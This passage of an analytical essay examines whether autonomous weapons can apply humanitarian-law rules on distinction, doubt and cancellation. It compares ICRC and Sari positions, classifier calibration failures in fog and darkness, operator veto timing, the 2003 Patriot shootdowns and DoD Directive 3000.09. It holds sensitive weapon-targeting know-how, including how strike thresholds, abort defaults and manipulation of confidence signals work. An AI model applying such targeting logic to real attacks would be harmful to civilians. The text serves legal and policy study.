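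So the expected total should bear on whether an officer may activate the weapon, and the observed total on whether anyone may activate it again. This implies a limit on the number of strikes per mission, which the ICRC recommends. If an army would accept no more than one expected wrongful engagement, a weapon whose targets only just pass a 95% threshold could make 20 strikes, and one with a 99% threshold could make 100. However, if the user could foresee that civilian vehicles would trigger the weapon, the ICRC would dispute that even one expected wrongful engagement is acceptable.

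### Can the judgment be a number?

The ICRC's more basic objection is that decisions about who is protected are contextual and qualitative, and "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a target profile. One of its examples is the white flag, which some states take as a sign of surrender and others only as a request to talk. A camera system might identify the flag as white with 99% confidence, but that would not show whether the soldier holding it means to surrender or only to talk.

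*Out of the Loop* replies that people still make the qualitative judgment, but they make it earlier. Someone decides how much doubt is too much and expresses it as a number, and a commander then decides whether that number suits the battlefield. As a rule of thumb, the weapon should not attack if a reasonable person with the same information would hold back. More doubt is tolerable where fighting is intense than where it is quiet, so a weapon whose threshold nobody can adjust might be lawful only in intense fighting. The article compares these thresholds to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, and predicts that armies will set the thresholds more strictly than the law requires because no person is in the loop.

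Any weapon that matches targets to a profile already contains a threshold. An anti-vehicle mine goes off above a pressure that somebody chose. A two-class classifier that reports the more likely class has a threshold of 50%, even if the design team never discussed how bad a wrongful engagement is. If the team declines to state a number, the weapon will still use one, and lawyers will find it harder to examine.

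This is a good argument that an autonomous weapon needs numbers, but it doesn't show that an adequate number exists. The ICRC could accept all of it and still conclude that armies should use such weapons only where the choice of number makes little difference, for instance against warships in waters without civilian traffic.

An example from *Out of the Loop* shows how much an advance judgment would have to cover for the reply to work. The article describes a hypothetical weapon with a preset limit on civilian deaths for each type of target, and suggests that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander looking at a particular tank might well accept that value, but a preset limit also applies to tanks that nobody has seen yet, including one that is out of fuel and days from the front. The article proposes letting the limit vary, for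 example with the number of tanks and the direction in which they are moving. This would help, but somebody must choose each adjustment in advance too, and the list of relevant facts has no obvious end.

Both sides agree that a person must make the judgment, but they differ on whether anyone can make it properly before the target has appeared. That seems possible for a submarine with a distinctive sonar signature. The ICRC has the better argument in the case of the truck with the tarpaulin, because the truck's present use matters most, and the person setting the threshold cannot know it.

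### A model of the legal tests

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, try to show in detail how software could apply the law's tests. Their design is theoretical and starts from NATO's procedure for choosing targets. It can use machine learning to interpret the situation and predict what an attack would do, but it applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so that investigators can later check why an option passed or failed. In outline, the system would work as follows:

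1. It lists the available options, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery.
2. It removes options aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining option and their probabilities, and ignores results below a cut-off, *t*.
4. It scores those results for military advantage and civilian harm, and weights the scores by probability.
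5. It checks that the harm is not excessive for the advantage, that no comparable target would endanger civilians less, and that the option offers the best balance of advantage and harm. It also checks weapons treaties and the commander's minimum goals.
6. It ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage. If none passes, there is no attack.

The system repeats these steps as new information arrives, so an option can fail after the weapon has launched. The model would carry out the duty to cancel this way, as long as the weapon can still turn away.

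The scores are the hardest part to justify. People could write the scoring formulas, or the software could learn to score new cases from examples rated by human annotators. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is probably the most controversial element of their approach. Everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but reasonable commanders might disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The cut-off *t* raises a similar problem. If it were 5%, the system would ignore a 4% chance of killing 40 patients in a clinic, although the expected loss is 1.6 lives. Zurek and colleagues don't set a value for *t*, but suggest that designers might exclude only extremely unlikely results.

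The tests can also interact badly. Suppose the ammunition truck has stopped beside the clinic, the harm must not exceed half the advantage, and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5.

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Small missile | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Shots at the tyres | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The bomb is disproportionate. The shots have the lowest ratio, so they alone pass the test for minimising harm, but they achieve too little for the commander. The missile is proportionate and would meet the commander's goals, but it fails the test for minimising harm because the shots have a lower ratio. The model runs its tests in parallel and requires an option to pass them all, so applied literally, it would call off the attack. The law is less strict, as Kwik and colleagues explain, because commanders need not choose a less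 harmful method that gives up too much military advantage. Designers could avoid this false abort by comparing only the options that meet the commander's goals.

The model's treatment of distinction is sounder in principle. Because the system removes unlawful targets before it weighs anything, no amount of military advantage can justify an attack on a civilian. But Zurek and colleagues assume that this filter works. They expect it to be feasible fairly soon for some tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, and much harder for others, such as recognising direct participation in hostilities. A real filter would often have to rely on a probability, and would need a threshold like *k* ÷ (1 + *k*) to decide which targets to remove. The model has settings for excessive harm, unlikely results and the commander's goals, but none for doubt about what the target is.

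## When a system's confidence does not measure legal doubt

Suppose designers add the missing setting, so that the weapon may strike only when its confidence is at least 95%. The weapon finds the truck with the tarpaulin, and its classifier reports 99%. That is the estimated probability that the object is a utility truck of the kind in the target profile. But the designers wanted the threshold to apply to the probability that the truck is a lawful target, which may be much lower.

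### Object, model and status

Three kinds of doubt can arise about the truck. Doubt about the object is uncertainty about what the camera has detected, which might be a utility truck, a bus or a combine harvester. Doubt about the model is uncertainty about whether the classifier works in these conditions, for instance because its developers trained it on dry summer roads and it is now snowing. Doubt about status is uncertainty about whether the truck is a military objective, and it can remain even when everyone agrees that the camera shows a utility truck with a covered load. Looking under the tarpaulin might not resolve all of it. If the load is flour for both a garrison and a village, lawyers could know every fact and still disagree about the truck's status.

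A confidence score measures, at best, doubt about what an object is. If a truck has a 0.99 probability of being the type the system is looking for, and half of the trucks of that type on this road are working for the army, the probability that it is a lawful target is 0.99 × 0.5, or just under 50%. Even a perfect classifier would raise that only to 50%. In the two-road example, the classifier was 45 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one, so a flag was evidence that the vehicle was military. But if the army has requisitioned one of two identical farm trucks, the classifier will flag both equally often, and a flag will not change the odds that a given truck is the requisitioned one.

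Doubt about the model is a different kind of doubt because it affects whether the system's 99% confidence is meaningful. One way to check for it is novelty rejection, which compares a new case with the training data.

### Measuring one thing to judge another

Engineers can build a target profile only from things that sensors can measure, such as shape, heat or radio emissions. The law depends on other facts, such as what a truck is being used for or whether a soldier has surrendered. The profile is therefore a proxy for those facts, and it is only as reliable as the correlation between them and what the sensors measure.

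Sari shows how much this link can vary. The Harpy confirms its target by detecting the radar emission that defines the target category, so a match leaves little to judge. Sari contrasts it with a more autonomous weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided munition that learns beforehand what a type of target looks like. Such a weapon would rely on learned features as substitutes for the legally relevant ones. That could work well for a tank, which is military regardless of how its crew is using it.

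A classifier's confidence is a poor measure of legal doubt about a requisitioned truck. The score would be 99% while the army was using the truck and still 99% after the farmer had it back. More training photographs wouldn't help, because the pictures labelled "military" and "civilian" would show the same truck. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that armies that regularly use civilian vehicles must mark them. A camera could detect the mark, but an army that is short of trucks has a reason to leave it off, since it would make the truck easier to target.

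### Soldiers who surrender or lie wounded

A uniform is a fairly good proxy for being a combatant, but a soldier still wears it after surrendering. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. To a weapon's sensors, these movements could look much like preparing to shoulder a weapon and attack.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that a machine can recognise surrender without reading the soldier's mind. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and machines can recognise the usual signs, such as dropping a rifle and raising both hands. The paper adds that some existing systems, such as certain South Korean sentry guns, reportedly do so already. This is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot, in principle, recognise surrender. But the weapon still needs a second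 detector for these signs, because confidence about the uniform, however high, does not show whether the soldier is surrendering.

That detector would also have to work well enough for its silence to count as evidence. Suppose one in five of the soldiers a weapon meets is surrendering, and that the detector catches 90% of them by day and never raises a false alarm. If it detects nothing, there is still a 2% chance that the soldier is surrendering. If it catches only 60% at night, that chance rises to 9%. With a 95% threshold, the weapon could fire by day but not at night, even if it were equally sure of the uniform both times. (The doubt rule covers civilian status and not surrender, so designers would have to justify a threshold here on other grounds.)

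Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise because they may give no signal. The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical care. An infrared camera that detects a warm, motionless body cannot easily distinguish an unconscious soldier from one who is asleep or lying in wait. The enemy may lawfully attack a soldier who is asleep or lying in wait, but nobody may attack one who is unconscious from wounds.

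*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law protects those whom an attacker should recognise as out of the fight, which depends on what information the attacker has. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look before they fire, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, and the law does not require it. On this view, how much a weapon's users must be able to recognise depends on the weapon's distance from the target and its sensors. That describes the law on pilots fairly, but it would be a poor principle for designing weapons, because an army could lower the standard by fitting a worse camera.

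Both sides accept a limit drawn from the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise the wounded could have that effect. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* agrees that anti-personnel weapons need at least minimal means of recognising the wounded, unless armies use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for single strikes.

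### What calibration measures

Even for doubt about the object, a threshold works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that, for example, nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Engineers usually check this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share that were correct, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions.

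| Confidence band | Vehicles | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 81% | 15 points |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 74% | 1 point |
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |

The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) across all confidence bands is just 3.8 points. But with a 90% threshold, only vehicles in the top band can trigger a strike, and in that band the classifier is wrong about one vehicle in five, rather than the one in 25 its confidence scores imply.

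The average can mislead in other ways. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a model can be calibrated but uninformative. If half the trucks on a road are military, a model that gives every truck a 50% chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the military trucks from the others. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, shows that the measured error depends heavily on whether researchers average over individual detections or over whole images.

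### Why calibration fails when conditions change

Calibration describes a model's record on a particular set of cases. If the weather, the season or the camera changes, that record may no longer show how often the model is right, but the model still calculates its scores in the same way. This can happen even without a dramatic change. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a model trained to read digits from two collections had an expected calibration error of about 1.5 points on those collections and 16.2 on a third.

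A recent test on road vehicles is closer to the weapon's task. Mahin, Das and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on a standard measure that combines how many objects it finds with how often its detections are right.

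Detection suffered most at night. The YOLO11m detector's truck score fell by 91%, from 0.63 to 0.06. It found only 5 of the 22 trucks in the night images, and about seven in eight of its truck detections were wrong. Yet its expected calibration error (ECE) improved slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014, probably because the night images contained 2,000 cars, so trucks hardly affected the average. ECE also leaves out the 17 trucks the detector missed, because an undetected object has no confidence score. A sample of 22 trucks is too small to measure the drop precisely, but all five detectors lost at least 73% of their truck score. One of them, DETR, was poorly calibrated even by day, and its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

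If a weapon's detector misses people walking beside a truck, the weapon may strike without registering any doubt, whereas missing the truck itself may let a lawful target escape. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night.

Lehmann and colleagues studied satellite and aerial images, which are closer to a drone's view. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 pre-trained image models and tested them on four collections of images with increasing amounts of artificial cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. Confidence fell much less. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was below 4 points on average for clean images but rose to between 32 and 82 points at the highest level, and almost every model was overconfident.

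A simple confidence threshold fails here because the model assigns high confidence to many of its wrong answers and so does not abstain on them. Standard remedies did little. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores by one number, failed when the researchers set that number using clean images, as developers without cloudy images would have to. A more elaborate classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

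Models pre-trained on satellite or aerial imagery became more overconfident than models pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Their internal representations changed less as the images got worse, which may be why their confidence stayed high, though the evidence is only correlational. The models' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud. The clouds were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to real weather. Still, an army that chose its classifier by testing it on clear days would have little idea how well calibrated it was on cloudy ones.

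Adjusting the scores for new conditions is difficult without labelled examples from those conditions. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), methods that rely on data from the old setting overestimate accuracy in the new one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the confidence scores more reliable, but the detector still located objects less accurately. The paper also notes that a threshold tuned on the training conditions doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate in other conditions.

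In the ICRC's view, users of a weapon must understand whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures affect its sensors and algorithms. If they cannot sufficiently predict the weapon's effects in the circumstances, an attack with it is indiscriminate, however high the classifier's confidence score.

### Why a second look may add nothing

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can take 300 pictures in ten seconds of a truck whose status is in doubt. But the pictures are not independent evidence, because much of what misleads a classifier, including the angle, the light and the gaps in the training data, stays the same from one picture to the next.

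On the rear road, an independent second flag raised the chance that a vehicle was military from 70% to 99%. Suppose instead that the same camera looks again and repeats its flag for 95% of the military vehicles it has already flagged and 90% of the civilian ones. The second flag multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 90, which raises the probability from 70% to 71%. More pictures help with random noise, such as a blurred frame, but do little when a civilian vehicle looks like a military one in every picture.

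Researchers face the same problem when they analyse video, because similar frames are not independent tests. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), which tests drone-detection systems, therefore calculates some of its margins of error by video sequence rather than by frame. Combining several models can fail to help for a similar reason. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers, but this did not correct the overconfidence. All five used the same internal features of each image, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

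Danish military guidance, which Sari cites, prefers several independent types of information about a target. But their independence helps only if they bear on the question in doubt. A camera, a radar and an infrared sensor may err independently about whether an object is a truck, but even if all three are right, they may not show who is using it. Evidence about use would have to come from another source, such as observing the truck as it unloads at a depot.

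Dependence between errors also affects how mistakes are spread across missions. With a 95% threshold, 100 strikes lead to five expected wrongful engagements whether or not the errors are independent. But if the weapon misidentifies one common model of farm truck, most missions may pass without a mistake and a few may kill dozens of families. An army could run several trials without seeing the problem.

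Enemy deception makes this worse, because an enemy who learns what a profile measures can try to exploit it, and every copy of the weapon has the same weakness. The confidence score is no safeguard, because someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to hide its errors while its overall accuracy stays high (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

### A fair comparison with people

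People also misread scenes, and can be just as confident when they do. The NATO crews at Djakovica mistook civilian vehicles for military ones. A pilot at 15,000 feet can't see who is using a truck either, and nobody requires pilots to report how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. If an autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes, it would be odd to reject it because its confidence was imperfect.

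That is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it depends on comparing machines with people, and neither Mahin and colleagues nor Lehmann and colleagues tested people on the same images. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests that a machine should recognise uniforms about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. This leaves open which human to choose, and the choice matters because almost any slow drone will look careful compared with a pilot in a fast jet.

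A fairer test would give trained operators the same video as the weapon, including footage from nights with poor conditions, and as much time as they would have in a real operation. The operators and the weapon would both have to decide whether to strike, not just identify the vehicle, which is easier. The testers would count wrongful engagements and false aborts for each, and would let the operators use the options they have in practice, such as asking for another aircraft or calling headquarters. They should also test operators who don't see the machine's suggestion, because people tend to defer to it. Because an attacker must take feasible precautions, the weapon should be compared with the best crew and equipment the army could actually have used.

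The test should include scenes that nobody planned for. An analyst would presumably notice that a picture was full of cloud, whereas the models in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment often gave a confident wrong answer. At Djakovica, someone eventually questioned the target because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. Probably nobody would have written that into a target profile beforehand. People notice such signs unreliably, and at Djakovica they did so too late for many of the victims, so it is worth measuring how often they notice them at all.

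### Aborting for the right reason

A weapon that aborted whenever its classifier's confidence fell below 95% would sometimes spare the family, but mostly by luck, such as when mud hid part of the truck, and it would still strike on a clear day. To abort because of legal doubt, the weapon would have to detect what caused that doubt.

Doubt about the object is the easiest to detect, since low confidence or disagreement between different sensors can reveal it. To detect doubt about the model, the weapon would need novelty rejection or a direct measure of the light and cloud. A warning is useful only if it arrives before the strike, so the speed of detection also matters. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which considers drones on search-and-rescue missions among other uses, examines both whether existing tools detect a change and how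 long they take.

When a target's status is in doubt, the weapon would need two kinds of evidence. It would have to recognise signs of protection, such as raised hands or children on a mattress. Sari discusses programming weapons to break off an attack as soon as they detect a risk to civilians, which would be less technically demanding than weighing the harm but would still require the weapon to detect the civilians. The weapon would also need positive evidence of military use, such as soldiers climbing out of the truck, because a lack of visible children doesn't show that the load is ammunition.

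The weapon should record which check failed, since the remedies differ. Another sensor may identify the object, and daylight may bring the model back within the conditions it was trained for. Someone may have to follow a truck for an hour to learn whose it is. If the weapon can do none of these things, it would have to abort for every truck with a tarpaulin, and its designers might as well remove such trucks from the target profile.

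## Who can cancel once the weapon is active

A weapon that cannot resolve uncertainty about the tarpaulin could refer the decision to a person. That requires someone who is watching, has a working link to the weapon and has the authority to cancel the attack. An autonomous weapon can operate without such a person, but its design may still provide for one. Lawyers disagree about which legal judgments people must complete before activating the weapon and which can wait until it has found a target.

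### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC wants people to make these judgments at the start. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Deciding whether an attack is lawful takes human judgment about the particular circumstances, and nobody may delegate that decision to a machine.
2. After activation, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without any further human decision.
3. People must therefore decide on lawfulness no later than activation.
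4. At that point they don't know what will trigger the weapon, so they must ensure that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
5. They can do this only under strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and only where there are no civilians.

The ICRC considers that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It compares activation to laying a mine, because a 1996 treaty on mines applies several of the rules on attacks as soon as someone lays the mine. An officer who sends the weapon down the road must therefore account in advance for every truck that might use that road, and for foreseeable changes such as an evacuation.

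Because the officer's duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while it is under way, the ICRC wants users to be able to monitor events and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. If an army has two autonomous weapons available and only one allows rapid intervention, the law may require it to use that one.

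Self-neutralisation is a poor substitute for intervention. An operator who sees the children on the mattress can stop that attack. A timer that disables the weapon after an hour limits how many trucks it can hit, but it doesn't protect a family that drives past after ten minutes.

### Why activation may be too early

Sari argues that activation is the wrong moment for completing these judgments:

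1. The duty to verify applies to the particular person or object that the weapon will strike, not to a category such as "enemy trucks".
2. At activation, there is no particular truck to verify.
3. So nobody can complete the duty at activation, and part of it remains until the weapon has found its target.
4. By then the weapon is doing the selecting. If only people may make legal assessments, nobody can complete the duty, and every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful.
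5. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.
6. They should therefore give up the claim that people can never delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

Proportionality has the same timing problem. Nobody can weigh the expected deaths in a clinic against the value of destroying a truck until they know that the truck has stopped beside the clinic. If the weapon has several possible targets, the duty to choose the one that endangers civilians least may also apply only after activation.

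The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks and reserves only the decision on lawfulness for people. Sari doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal decisions so neatly. A weapon that compares a shape with its target profile and requires a certain level of confidence is assessing whether its information is reliable, which is part of the duty to verify.

The ICRC could reply that a person can verify a target without having seen it. For example, an officer with good evidence that only enemy submarines produce a certain sonar signature in these waters has some basis for judging whichever submarine the weapon finds. This reply weakens the third step of Sari's argument, but only where the evidence covers everything that could match the profile. An officer who activates a weapon on a road full of requisitioned farm trucks will not have such evidence.

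The ICRC and Sari therefore hold similar positions on submarines but differ widely on trucks. The ICRC would not allow autonomous weapons on roads at all, while Sari would allow them there if they could verify targets well enough. Sari seems to have the better argument about timing, because the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack, which would be pointless if they had settled everything at activation. But this doesn't show that today's machines can make the remaining judgments. Sari says that depends on the technology and the circumstances.

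### Can a machine apply the doubt rule?

One objection to delegation concerns the word "doubt". Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, argues that some rules were clearly written with human cognition in mind, and that the presumption for civilian objects is the clearest case. A state may therefore have to leave such rules to people. Sari replies that the presumption sets out what must happen when information is insufficient but does not specify who or what must apply the test. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence in a match drops below a set level treats the object as civilian, as the rule requires.

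On that reading, the doubt rule works much like selective prediction. The reply is convincing about who may apply the rule, but it depends on the system having low confidence whenever there is legal doubt, which isn't the case with the truck with the tarpaulin. Sari treats such a failure as a defect in the system and its programming. That is fair, but it means that holding fire at low confidence satisfies the rule only if the weapon's confidence is low when there is legal doubt.

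Sari argues that even when a machine is capable, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to take part if they could feasibly verify the target themselves with greater confidence, other things being equal. But an army may leave them out if their involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage almost disappears.

That exception needs a limit, because an army could make human verification impractical by buying weapons that are too fast to supervise. The ICRC's rule closes this loophole by requiring attackers to consider precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Sari's test could include the same rule without reserving every legal judgment for people.

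### Two weapons compared

How much remains to be verified after activation depends on what kind of target the weapon is set to match. The Harpy searches an area for enemy radars, and nobody needs to know their positions beforehand. Sari compares it with a hypothetical system modelled on the SPICE-250. The real SPICE-250 is less autonomous in standard use, because a pilot selects the type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon. If the weapon can't find that target, the user's policy determines whether it may attack another. Sari's version searches for several types of target, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery, and chooses among those it finds.

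| | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide beforehand** | Types of radar, search area, how close a match must be | Types of target, search area, how close a match must be, order of priority |
| **The weapon matches** | Radar emissions against a stored library | Camera images against learned features |
| **Between match and strike** | It attacks as soon as it confirms a match | It ranks targets, tracks one and confirms the match again |
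| **It breaks off if** | The radar stops emitting | The final match fails |

The Harpy's signal match leaves little to determine about the radar itself, but it doesn't show who is nearby. A radar operating beside a crowded clinic will keep emitting, so nothing will trigger an abort in a weapon that relies on the signal alone.

The second system has a camera, so its designers could in principle train it to detect people near the target. But because it relies on learned features, it is more likely to misidentify the target. It also has to keep tracking the object it matched until the strike. If it loses that object briefly and then locks on to a similar vehicle, its earlier check doesn't apply to the new one.

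Learning during the mission makes the division of work between people and the weapon harder to maintain. A weapon that learns what a howitzer looks like before the mission is applying a category that people have approved. Sari warns that if it keeps adjusting the features or the threshold during the mission, it becomes unclear whether it is applying that category or making a new one. The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after an attack has begun, because the user may be unable to predict what the weapon will strike.

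### Three ways to complete the judgment

Sari sets out three ways for an army to meet the duties that arise after activation. Suppose the weapon has established that a truck is carrying ammunition, but the truck has just stopped beside the clinic.

The first is to return the decision to a person. The weapon sends its pictures to an operator, who weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. This leaves a difficult judgment to someone who can make it, but it takes time and requires a working link. The operator also needs to know things the pictures may not show, such as whether the clinic is occupied and how badly the enemy needs the ammunition.

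The second is to automate the judgment. Zurek and colleagues model how software might do this by scoring harm and advantage. According to Sari, almost everyone agrees that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the contextual, value-based judgments it requires. The software might count the people outside the clinic correctly and still have no acceptable way to decide how many deaths hitting the truck would justify.

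The third is to have the weapon disengage as soon as it detects any risk to civilians or their property. The weapon then never has to make a proportionality judgment, but this severely limits where it is useful. Sari adds that avoiding all risk to civilian objects is harder than avoiding risk to civilians. A weapon might wait until nobody is near the truck, but the houses, fences and power lines will still be there.

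An army could combine the first and third options by having the weapon suspend its attack at any sign of civilians and then call an operator. The weapon could hold back on its own, but a person would have to approve anything riskier. This seems the most sensible arrangement for a weapon with a reliable link, though it still depends on the weapon detecting the clinic.

### How much time the operator has

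Suppose a drone flying at 40 metres per second detects a truck from 2,000 metres away and can turn aside until it is 200 metres away. That leaves 45 seconds to cancel the attack. If the pictures take two seconds to reach the operator and the order takes two seconds to return, the operator has 41 seconds to understand the scene and decide. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would leave the operator about three seconds, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to find out whose truck it is.

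A drone that can circle can gain time simply by calling before it dives. The decision then becomes whether to start an attack instead of whether to divert one already under way. Calling before the dive also makes it easier to ask for another sensor or check with headquarters.

Supervising several weapons uses up this time quickly. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, each drone refers six trucks an hour at random moments, and each decision takes 30 seconds. Deciding on every truck would take only half of each hour, but if a referral lapses whenever the operator is busy with another, about a third will go unanswered, rising to half with 20 drones.

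Learning to defer would help choose which trucks to refer to the operator, but it would have to account for how busy the operator is. An operator who judges better than the weapon with two minutes per truck may judge worse than it with only ten seconds.

### When nobody answers

The operator may be busy, or the enemy may have jammed the link, so designers have to choose what the weapon does when nobody answers. It can strike unless someone objects, or strike only if someone approves. The two designs can give the same results when an operator answers every call, but if nobody answers, the first strikes and the second aborts.

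In the rear-road example, the classifier flagged 45 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones. Suppose the weapon refers all 64 to the operator, who answers two-thirds of the referrals, always correctly. If the weapon strikes when nobody answers, it hits about six civilian vehicles. If it aborts instead, 15 military vehicles escape. If each wrongful engagement counts as 19 times as bad as a false abort, the loss is about 120 for striking and 15 for aborting.

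The weapon should also abort for a reason that doesn't depend on these numbers. If it referred the truck to an operator because its confidence was too low to strike, getting no reply gives it no new evidence about the truck, so it should do what it would have done without an operator. If the design treated silence as permission, a radio failure could lead the weapon to strike a doubtful target.

Aborting by default has a military disadvantage, because an enemy can then protect every doubtful target in the area by jamming the link. This gives armies a reason to do without the link, as the Russian designers of the drones found around Zaporizhzhia apparently did. If the link may return, the weapon can suspend the attack and circle until its fuel runs low. It then needs somewhere safe to land or a way to neutralise itself, so the ICRC's second safeguard is useful here.

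The case for firing by default is much stronger when a missile is about to hit a ship. There may be only seconds to respond, and a false abort could kill the crew. There is usually less doubt about the target, because few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile, but the system could still misidentify what is coming.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down allied aircraft twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile.

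The British board of inquiry into the first shootdown found that the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. A short suspension might therefore have saved the Tornado, although a crew that believed a missile was coming had reason not to wait.

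In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements against ballistic missiles during a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns bring the total to eleven engagements, about 18% of them against friendly aircraft. Like the rear road, the sky contained few real targets and many objects that the system must not hit. The board also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

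Article 57 does not protect an army's own pilots, so these were not breaches of the duty to cancel. But they show that a human veto is a weak safeguard when the person has a minute to decide, little outside information and training that encourages them to agree with the machine.

### People who agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

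The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the experiment can't show how a trained crew would behave under attack. It does suggest that a little training may not be enough, since people who know something about AI may trust it more than those who know nothing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) looks at organisations as well as individuals. It compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, and highlights differences in how the two services train crews and manage automation.

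On the rear road, an operator who examined each picture independently and rejected 90% of the 19 civilian vehicles would leave about two wrongful engagements. If, half the time, the same operator instead accepted the machine's flag without examining the picture, the number would rise to between ten and eleven. A person would still approve every strike but would prevent fewer than half of the mistakes.

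### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing, so it must stop if no operator responds.

This rule applies only when a weapon can't keep within the limits of its mission. Doubt about a target does not trigger it. A drone that hits the family's truck inside the approved area and within the approved hour might satisfy this clause, though other rules would still apply. The directive's first version, from 2012, also required that unmanned weapons whose operators select the targets be designed not to choose new ones after losing communications. That requirement did not cover fully autonomous weapons, which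 are designed to choose targets without an operator.

The directive is departmental policy and is due to change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive will also be reviewed yearly, its first fixed revision cycle since 2012. No new version appears to have been published by early December.

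In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the senator's list of existing safeguards, one of which is that weapons "allow for termination". Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* recommends that the update tighten the directive's definitions rather than rewrite the directive.

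CSIS proposes a larger change: treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system in its own right. A cancellation would then have to reach every part of the system that could act on the old decision. If an operator calls off one drone but the software that assigned the truck still lists it as a target, another drone may attack it a minute later.

### What states have agreed

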